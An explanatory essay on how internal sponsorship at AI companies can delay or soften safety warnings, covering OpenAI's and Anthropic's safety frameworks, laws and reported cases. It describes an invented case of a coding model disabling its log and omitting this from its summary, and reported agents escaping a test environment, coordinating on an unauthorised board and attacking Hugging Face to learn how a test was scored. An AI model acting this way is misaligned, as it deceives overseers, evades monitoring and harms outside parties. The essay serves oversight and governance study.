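# Internal sponsorship and the escalation of safety concerns at AI companies

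## How a release is decided and where a sponsor can affect it

Internal sponsorship is a senior person's backing for a project inside an organisation. At a company that builds large AI models, the project may be a new model, a product that runs on one, or a tool for the company's own researchers. The sponsor finds the money, staff and computing power, argues for the project in senior meetings and often has a say in the launch date. Other employees test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and some of their findings are reasons to delay the release. Escalation means passing such a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. That person may be the sponsor, or may have heard about the project only from the sponsor for months. How often sponsorship delays or weakens a warning is hard to establish, and depends on how companies decide on a release.

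### What sponsors do, and why companies want them

*How do perceived project performance risk and management priority affect project sponsorship* (Liu and Yetton, 2006) draws on earlier research to give four reasons for having a sponsor. First, a project needs commitments from people its manager cannot command. Second, the manager is rarely in the meetings where strategy changes, so someone has to pass on the decisions. Third, money and staff go to whoever bargains well, and a project manager bargains from a weak position, so it helps to have a senior person who will "provide air cover for the troops". Fourth, a temporary team tends to come second to permanent operations unless someone important visibly wants it to succeed. The bargaining is sharper at an AI company because training, paying customers and safety tests all compete for computing power.

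There is some evidence that sponsors help, but it is thin. Liu and Yetton sent a questionnaire to 746 Australian project and programme managers and got 95 answers. Managers rated their own business units, and those whose units gave more of their IT projects a sponsor reported somewhat better products (a standardised coefficient of 0.22, which is small) but no statistically significant gain in delivering projects within their constraints. The survey's findings on where units appointed sponsors matter more for safety. Units appointed them where senior management cared most about hitting the project's targets, but showed no significant tendency to do so where the risk of missing those targets was high. Because the survey measured the risk of missing targets, the result applies to dangerous products only by analogy. By that analogy, the AI model with the strongest backing would be the one the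 company most wants to ship, regardless of its hazards.

A sponsor's air cover deserves attention because it protects a project from rival claims on its budget and release date, and a busy sponsor can mistake a safety concern for another rival claim. A sponsor who takes the concern seriously can also use that influence to get a tester three extra weeks with one phone call.

Few public sources name an AI model's sponsor, so outsiders have to infer who it was from who set the deadline, who argued for release and who made the decision. Sometimes one person did all three, as when a chief executive has publicly promised a launch date.

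### One finding on its way up

In an invented case, a company is five weeks from releasing a model that writes and runs code. A tester gives the model 200 long tasks on a machine that logs every command. In nine of them, the model turns off the log, finishes the task and doesn't mention in its final summary that it turned off the log.

The tester tells her team lead, who asks whether the instructions prompted the behaviour and whether it is specific to one machine. It appeared in nine of 200 runs, or 4.5 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent. Two thousand runs would narrow the estimate to within about a percentage point and might show what triggers the behaviour, but they would take a week of computing time that nobody has budgeted for.

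The lead writes up the finding for the review body, the group that examines the safety evidence on a model and advises on or decides its release. By then, someone has made a scoping decision, which determines whether a new or changed model needs a safety review. If the new model counts as a minor update to one already on sale, there may be no meeting to discuss the finding.

If the company has a review body, that body can advise release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives this range of options for the company's own Safety Advisory Group. The advice goes to the decision-maker, the person or body whose approval allows training, internal use or release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

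A board is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Non-executive directors are supposed to oversee the executives, but *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) points out that the directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. If the executives regard the issue with the logs as settled, the directors may never hear of it. The tester's last resort is to take it outside the company, to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist.

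The finding also gets shorter at each level of review. The tester has 200 transcripts, the lead has six pages, the review body has a slide, and the board paper may have a single line. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since senior people can't read 200 transcripts, but someone still decides what to tell the board.

### Builders, challengers and auditors

A sponsor's influence over testing depends largely on whom the tester works for. Many industries divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first line builds the product and manages its risks, the second advises on those risks and challenges the first without owning the product, and the third, internal audit, checks both and reports to the board. A sponsor normally belongs to the first line. If the tester reports to the project's head, she is in the first line too, and her performance appraisal may go to the sponsor.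 If she belongs to a separate safety or risk team, she has some distance from the sponsor.

Second-line roles have only some independence, though. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the best-known version of the three lines model, held in its previous position paper that these roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, and reserved real independence for audit. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new text replaced that paper on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), written for an accounting firm, reports that the core structure survived.

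The three lines model is useful only as vocabulary. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in which 75 per cent said their organisation followed the model, but he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. In 2022 he also saw no public sign that the big technology firms or the smaller AI labs had adopted it, and he thought that the labs' safety and policy teams rarely considered themselves responsible for risk management. These observations are four years old, but they are still a reason not to assume that a "safety team" at an AI company is a second line in the sense that banks use the term.

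### Five points of influence

A sponsor can affect the log finding at five points.

1. Time and resources for testing. The lead wants 2,000 runs, and the sponsor has a grip on the launch date and perhaps on the computing budget. A refusal need not mention safety at all: the chips are busy and the date is fixed. The review body then gets nine runs out of 200, which looks like weak evidence because nobody paid for better.

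2. The wording of the report. "The model disabled monitoring and did not disclose it" and "in rare cases the model changed logging settings" describe the same nine runs. Project staff often comment on drafts, and they should, since they know the system. But reviewers outside the project may not notice that they see only what the project chooses to show them, a criticism of the three lines that Schuett passes on from earlier work.

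3. The scoping decision. If the sponsor convinces colleagues that this is a routine update, the model skips review. Influence at this point leaves little trace, because no meeting took place and nobody turned down any advice.

4. The decision itself. The sponsor is probably in the room, and may be the decision-maker. The tester is probably not in the room.

5. The treatment of the person who objected. This comes too late to change the fate of the log finding. It changes the next one, because other testers notice what happened to their colleague.

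None of this requires the sponsor to do anything. People who know what a senior person wants may keep bad news to themselves, which researchers call the mum effect. A decision-maker may also hear the bad news and still fail to act on it, which researchers call the deaf effect.

### Telling interference from disagreement

Four different things can go wrong with a concern, and accounts of real cases tend to run them together. Delay means that the concern arrives too late to matter. Softening means that it arrives weaker than the evidence behind it. An override is a decision to proceed against the advice of a review body or safety team. Retaliation is harm to the person who objected, because of the objection. All of them differ from the ordinary case in which the decision-maker hears the concern, weighs it and disagrees with the tester. For the log finding, the evidence would look something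 like this:

| | What happens | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The 2,000 runs start after the launch | Dated requests for computing time, the replies, and the name of whoever held the launch date fixed | A shortage that held up other teams just as long |
| Softening | "Disabled monitoring" becomes "changed settings" | Successive drafts with the editors' names, set beside the transcripts | New runs that showed the first account was too strong |
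| Override | The review body advises waiting and the company releases | The advice, dated before the decision, and the decision-maker's reasons | A fix made after the advice that dealt with the problem |
| Retaliation | The tester loses her role, her bonus or her access to models | Appraisals from before and after, and the fortunes of colleagues who kept quiet | A reorganisation already under way |
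| Ordinary disagreement | The decision-maker reads the full finding and releases anyway | Reasons that deal with the nine runs, and a tester who agrees that her case got a fair account | Reasons that someone composed afterwards |

An override is hard to interpret. A decision-maker may listen carefully to a review body, reject its advice and be right, in which case the override is an ordinary disagreement at a higher level. An override shows only that the decision went against the advice. Showing anything worse requires knowing the reasons and the sponsor's part in them. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and treat the absence of an override as proof that the process worked. If someone softened the report early on, the review body will approve the release and the record will contain no override. A clean record can therefore mean either that warnings got through and were answered well,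 or that they never arrived in a form anyone could reject.

A concern can be delayed without the sponsor having caused the delay. The best test would be whether similar findings about projects without a powerful backer moved faster through the same company, but outsiders almost never have the records to check. They usually have the objector's account, and the objector knows what she sent up but not what the decision-maker read. The outcome doesn't settle much either, because a release can be harmless even if a warning was suppressed, and disastrous even if people weighed the warning honestly but misjudged it.

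### Use inside the company comes first

External release makes a model available to customers or the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment often starts well before external release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it to the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to staff from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Its definition of internal use also includes versions of public models that staff run with fewer safety filters.

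An unreleased model can still do damage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

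Stix and colleagues thought in 2025 that internal use of AI models gets less review than external release. They reasoned that safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff who want its full capability have a reason to leave them off, and that internal use puts less of a company's reputation with customers at stake. They called the comparison speculative because they had no outside view of what companies do. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) observe that external deployment gives regulators signals to watch that internal deployment does not. Some written rules are consistent with less review of internal use. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

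The gap may be closing, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next and monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools. This is OpenAI's own account of rules it tightened after the Hugging Face break-in. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, employees can give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and infrastructure.

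Internal use also changes the sponsor's position. There may be no launch date, and so no fixed point at which a review has to happen. This makes the scoping decision more important, because someone has to decide when use has grown from a few researchers trying out a model to a company relying on it. The sponsor may also be a user, such as a research head whose own team works faster with the model. Suppose the tester had found the log problem after 300 engineers had been using the model for two months. She would then be asking the company to take a tool away from people in the middle of their work, and every further month of use would add to the company's investment in it. Management researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for investing still more in a course of action after bad news about it.

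## What company rules and laws say about who decides

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision about a model. Specialist staff advise them, and the board finds out at some stage. A chief executive who has promised customers or investors a new model is its sponsor, and may then have to rule on a warning about it. Neither company's published procedure requires anyone with a stake in the launch to stand aside.

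The procedures are part of the companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on how a company assesses and responds to severe risks from its models. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it, although some laws now attach consequences to what the frameworks contain.

### OpenAI's leadership can decide without its advisers

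OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the old version. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated the Astra model "Critical", the framework's top level, for hacking ability and linked to the 2025 announcement.

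The framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. At both levels the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Whether they do is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

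OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises it. The 2025 framework did not name the members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article published the same day as the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the head of a project sits on the group that reviews it.

One clause in the framework allows leadership to decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's reason is that the group should not be able to block a decision by prolonging discussion. That makes sense in an emergency. If a model starts attacking other people's computers, nobody should have to wait for a quorum before shutting it down. But the clause also covers decisions to launch. In the invented case of the model that turned off its log, leadership could approve the release on Tuesday while the group was still waiting for the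 2,000 extra runs due on Friday. The record would show no override, because the group would not yet have given any advice. A narrower clause could let leadership skip the group only to halt or restrict a model. Leadership could then still act quickly in an emergency, but could not approve a launch without the group's participation.

Another clause lets the board reverse leadership's decision and order a different course, which on paper is a serious check. The board's Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions and can demand information. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. The committee's membership is also the closest thing to a recusal rule in OpenAI's arrangements. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the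 committee and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was no longer a member.

A power to reverse is hard to use because it applies to decisions already made. The committee has to hear about the decision in time, disagree with better-informed executives, and perhaps withdraw a model that people already use. The burden therefore falls on whoever wants the launch undone. If nothing could go ahead until the committee agreed, the sponsor would have to persuade it before the launch.

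OpenAI's November 2026 account of its staged safety reviews does not make clear how much reaches the advisory group. The company writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. Perhaps this just means that routine cases don't need a meeting of senior people, which would be sensible. It still implies that someone makes a scoping decision by sorting the routine cases from the rest.

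### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The advisory group depends on other people's tests and reports, so it matters who produces them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's "technical strategy and execution". By August 2026 people were publicly arguing about whether the company still had a Preparedness team.

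The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

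An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web printed the denial above the article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

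Both accounts describe senior specialists who each own a subject, which The Next Web treats as undisputed, but they differ over whether these specialists still make up a team. For a tester with a warning, who writes the specialists' appraisals and sets their deadlines matters more than what the team is called. If the specialists all answer to the head of safety, as OpenAI maintains, they have some distance from the people building the product. But they are closer to the first line if they spend their days inside teams that are trying to ship a model, regardless of the organisation chart. The phrase "existing teams" could describe either arrangement.

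Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain could have it, if OpenAI has described the reporting lines correctly. But dividing the work by subject has an obvious weakness, because some findings don't fit any subject. A model that turns off its own log, for example, is not a biological risk, and it isn't clearly a cyber risk or a case of self-improvement, so three busy specialists could each reasonably assume that it was someone else's responsibility.

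### Anthropic's executives decide, then tell the board

Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between February and July 2026. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It centres on the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit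 Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors.

Sending the internal comments along with the report is a good idea because the board then receives the criticism as well as the conclusion. At least 200 employees also see the report without redactions, so if a tester's warning is dropped from the final text, there is a fair chance somebody will notice. But none of this delays the decision, because the executives have already made it.

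The officer approves decisions on development and deployment, judges what the policy means, oversees the resources for carrying it out and is one of the people who receive reports that the company has broken it. He is therefore one of the two decision-makers as well as a second-line adviser. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, which was planning to sell shares to the public that same month. A co-founder presumably has a strong interest in the company's success, but that does not make him the sponsor of any particular model, and there is no public evidence that it has swayed his decisions. McCandlish also leads much of Anthropic's safety work, according to a post of his reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

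The policy has no conflict-of-interest rule for either decision-maker, but it has a strict one for outside reviewers. An organisation that reviews a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in that organisation. None of these people may be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The company could fairly answer that every executive has a stake in it, but it could have applied a weaker version of the rule, such as having the trust decide when the chief executive has publicly committed to a date.

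The policy also has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. If both have to approve, which is the natural reading, the officer has a veto. The strength of that veto depends on who can appoint or dismiss him, which the policy doesn't specify.

Under general company law, a board can normally overrule its chief executive, but the policy sets out no procedure for doing so. In one case, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report before the company goes ahead. This applies when "marginal risk" plays a major part in the decision, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's because nothing counts as approved until both bodies have agreed.

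The two executives can approve the report on their own if they conclude that the risk is simply low, but they need the board and the trust if they conclude that the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic's share is small. This means that a sponsor who is sure a model is safe faces less scrutiny than one who admits to doubts.

This version also leaves more to judgement. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. Under the older rule, executives could tell an impatient sponsor that the policy required them to reduce the risk.

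### Deciding when outside review is required

According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the choice of reviewers. Without such a request, Anthropic must get a full outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusions.

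The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each rule alone that the redactions are that heavy. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether a model is "highly capable". A model qualifies if "we conclude" that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason and further acceleration looks likely.

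In November 2026 this wording led to two statements from Anthropic that seemed to conflict. The company was preparing to sell shares, and it told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that the company admitted it had not always spotted such acceleration promptly. On 10 November it filed an amendment announcing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, in the technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the amendment is about the company's research and the technical report is about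 a single model.

Both can be true, but then it is unclear whether Anthropic must get an outside review. The requirement applies when a model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has crossed it without naming a model that did. One could also read the policy the other way, since it describes the threshold as reflecting the company's definition of a highly capable model. The officer interprets the policy, so one of the two people who made the decision also determines whether outsiders must check it.

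Before the duty applied, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, a private version of its August Risk Report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR doubted the scoping decision, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, five days before the company's announcement, though the timing doesn't show that METR changed anyone's mind.

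METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and computing credit to run them. The limits on this review came from Anthropic's right to redact anything that was not public, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made. According to NDTV, the redactions restricted how METR could present its more detailed estimates of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. McCandlish wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a sponsor would also give them, and an outsider can't tell the difference without seeing the redacted text.

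Timing limits what even a mandatory outside review can change, because the reviewers comment after the executives have approved the report. Under the policy, reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust look at the report.

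The check on internal use comes even later. If Anthropic starts using a powerful new model in-house between Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it reached that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If the company determines that the model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed in public, it must produce a separate analysis within 30 days. Some review also happens beforehand, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section to it. For the tester whose finding concerns a tool that 300 engineers already use, the report would come months after those engineers started using it.

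Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are more ambitious than its own commitments. It recommends that a company that has reached the automated-research threshold have controls to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on using models internally. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally, but it accepts the principle that a safety rule may have to bind even a company's most senior person. The recommendation covers the use of models, not their release.

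### Other companies, and a study of twelve frameworks

The 2025 frameworks of four other large developers give less detail about who decides. Google DeepMind's corporate governance bodies judge whether the safety case for a dangerous model is adequate. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more testing or require stronger protections. Microsoft gives the decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or to their delegates, and places the framework under its ordinary internal audit and board oversight. xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each main area of danger. Testers benefit from knowing who the risk owners are, but they can't tell from the title alone whether a risk owner can stop a launch.

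*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is the most detailed comparison of companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work at or with SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall under four headings, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the paper gives the supporting quotation, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

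The marks were low, with a median of 18 per cent overall. Anthropic scored highest with 34 and Cohere lowest with 8. For governance, the part that deals with who decides and who checks, the median was 20 per cent. A company that copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 75 per cent for governance and 54 per cent overall. The gap of 55 points between the governance median and this "peer ceiling" was the largest of the four parts. So most of what the governance criteria call for already exists in writing at one AI company or another, and a company could appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without a research breakthrough.

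Few of the companies had an executive risk officer or internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic got 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and Abu Dhabi-based G42 got 25 per cent each for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also criticise most companies for attaching phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to big steps like pausing development. The researchers often couldn't tell who had the final decision or a veto.

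These scores rate documents, and the authors warn that a company may behave better or worse than its document. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, which matters particularly for the risk officer. Anthropic's 75 per cent means that the job exists and that the company describes it in detail. The score doesn't measure whether a co-founder who shares the final decision is independent enough to stop one.

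The scores are also out of date for at least one company. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force when the study came out in December 2025, and the company has since rewritten the policy completely. The study had already reported that some commitments became weaker between versions without a clear explanation. When a company revises its policy often, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting rules that didn't work or removing ones that were about to become inconvenient.

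### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of severe, large-scale harm. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary (Meta refused), but a company that signs must give the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria.

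The code comes closer than most rules to addressing the problem of sponsors. Companies that sign it must allocate responsibility for systemic risk at every level. They must assign responsibility for owning the risk, for supporting and monitoring the work, for overseeing it, and for assuring the board or a similar body that the arrangements are adequate. This is close to the three lines model. Signatories also undertake to give the staff who assess risk enough independence, and the right incentives, to keep their assessments unbiased. A tester whose bonus depended on the launch date would have a good argument that her employer was in breach. The code doesn't specify who must make the final decision, or bar the sponsor from making it.

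California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use one extensively in-house, and what internal governance ensures that this happens. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. That is a small amount for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. The duty to follow the framework may matter more, because it gives an employee something definite to cite.

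California lets each company choose its own decision procedure, then holds the company to what it wrote. A firm could comply by writing that the chief executive decides everything. This gives companies an incentive to put as little as possible into the enforceable document. OpenAI and Anthropic now both handle such laws in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover SB 53 and the European code, and described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

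The clauses on who advises, who decides and who can reverse the decision are in companies' more ambitious plans, not their plain legal documents. A regulator may have trouble enforcing those plans, though it would be quite reasonable for a company to keep them separate from its legal document. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that its compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

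The law may apply to AI systems that a company deploys only internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included use inside the company. They also proposed that each developer set up an oversight board to supervise decisions about internal use and a technical team to monitor the models and enforce the rules. Someone other than the research head who relies on a tool would then decide whether staff may keep using it.

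Illinois' SB 315 uses audits instead. An audit can catch a company that skipped its own review, but is much less likely to catch one that softened the evidence before the review. Anthropic, for example, has already committed to paying a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The policy limits this check to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". An auditor working to those terms could confirm that the two executives had received and approved the report, but judging the report's quality would be outside the auditor's task.

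### The White House accord, embedded evaluators and a draft federal bill

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on what it called "super intelligence" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Stelling and colleagues had found these arrangements missing from most frameworks, so the accord would be a real improvement if the companies carried it out fully. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could also satisfy it with a committee that meets twice a year and reads only what executives choose to send it.

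Embedded evaluators might have more effect on how a warning is escalated. These are people from an outside organisation who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. No law requires either company to keep its promise. McCandlish said that METR's review of Anthropic was a separate project that had begun well before Amodei's pledge.

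An embedded evaluator is appealing because she could read the tester's 200 transcripts herself and be there while the team was still arguing about the wording. An auditor normally arrives after the decision, and a board member sees a summary. But the evaluator would have no vote on the launch, so her influence would depend on whom she was free to tell, how quickly, and whether the company could redact what she wrote. METR had excellent access for 11 weeks and still had to leave gaps in what it published.

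At the end of November Amodei proposed making some of this compulsory. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the law would give evaluators employee-like access. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable. The power to block would then also belong to someone outside the company, and no sponsor could set that person's budget or write their appraisal.

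Anthropic had also shared a draft federal bill with Congress, which leaked in the autumn. Thezvi wrote that it would have displaced so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. According to the same post, Calvin said the draft seemed designed to keep states from blocking dangerous deployments while setting an enormously high bar for the federal government to block one, but granted that it also had good provisions. The draft has no legal force and does not change California's duties. If Congress passed a similar law, it could displace state duties on published frameworks, and employees who can now cite a published framework would need to check whether it still applied.

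## Reported cases in which a warning did not stop the work

Company rules give executives wide discretion, and in a handful of reported cases, work went ahead after someone raised a concern. Most of these cases come from OpenAI. This may reflect how OpenAI behaves, but its cases may also be more likely to become public, because its employees often talk to reporters and several of its former leaders testified under oath in a lawsuit in 2026.

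### The 2026 emails about monitoring

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman first reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September).

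The headline is slightly unfair, because the employees did get an answer. Their concern reached people with the authority to act on it, apparently in the employees' own words rather than in a softened version. But the answer, as the reporters describe it, was about the schedule. This looks more like the deaf effect than simple disagreement, because an executive who disagreed would have explained why the existing monitoring was good enough, or why better monitoring wasn't worth the time it would take.

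The reporters saw messages in which the employees described their concern. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, who were not authorised to speak and whom the article does not name. In the full text, which DT Next reprinted, two employees also said that colleagues had been raising concerns about testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly each time.

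Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said that the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He did not deny in his published remarks that the exchange took place. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the lawsuit gives little reason to doubt messages the paper's reporters had read.

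The emails are about the time and resources for testing, the first of the five points where a sponsor can affect a concern. The employees wanted closer supervision of the tests, and the executives put the release date first. That reply is the only evidence of a sponsor's influence. Frenkel and colleagues don't identify the executives who sent it or the person who set the dates. Elsewhere they mention two executives who made many of the daily security decisions, but they don't connect either one to the emails. An executive with no stake in the models could have sent the same reply because somebody else had set the date.

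### What the Hugging Face break-in proves about the warning

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

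The employees' warning looks well justified in hindsight. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to its technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had been watching its tests closely, it should have noticed 70,000 unauthorised messages before Hugging Face noticed the attack.

The safeguards the employees wanted might not have prevented the attack. The public doesn't know what they asked for, and "monitoring" can mean that someone reads the logs the next morning or that a program cuts an agent's connection the moment it tries to leave the test environment. Reading the logs might have shortened the three-day attack, but only something like the automatic cut-off could have stopped it at the start. The emails also predate the attack by months, and nothing published so far shows that they concerned the same models or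 test.

After July, OpenAI installed new safeguards with full knowledge of the break-in, but in September its latest model got past them and reached the internet. A review of older records then found other unauthorised access that no one had detected. The safeguards that two employees proposed before the break-in could therefore also have failed.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that models of theirs escaped test environments and attacked other computers. The problem may therefore have been hard for everyone, and OpenAI's schedule may have mattered less than it seems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, told the Times that it was in some sense an "OpenAI-specific problem", though he thought the other companies were not much better. He blamed very bad security, and sloppy training that had given the models a tendency to behave this way.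 If he is right about the training, better monitoring would have caught the behaviour without removing its cause.

None of this excuses the reply. Executives who hear that nobody is properly watching a powerful model during its tests have a good reason to pause the tests or assign someone to watch. The later attack makes the warning look more reasonable, but the executives' decision must be judged on what they knew when they received the emails.

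### Warnings from outside OpenAI

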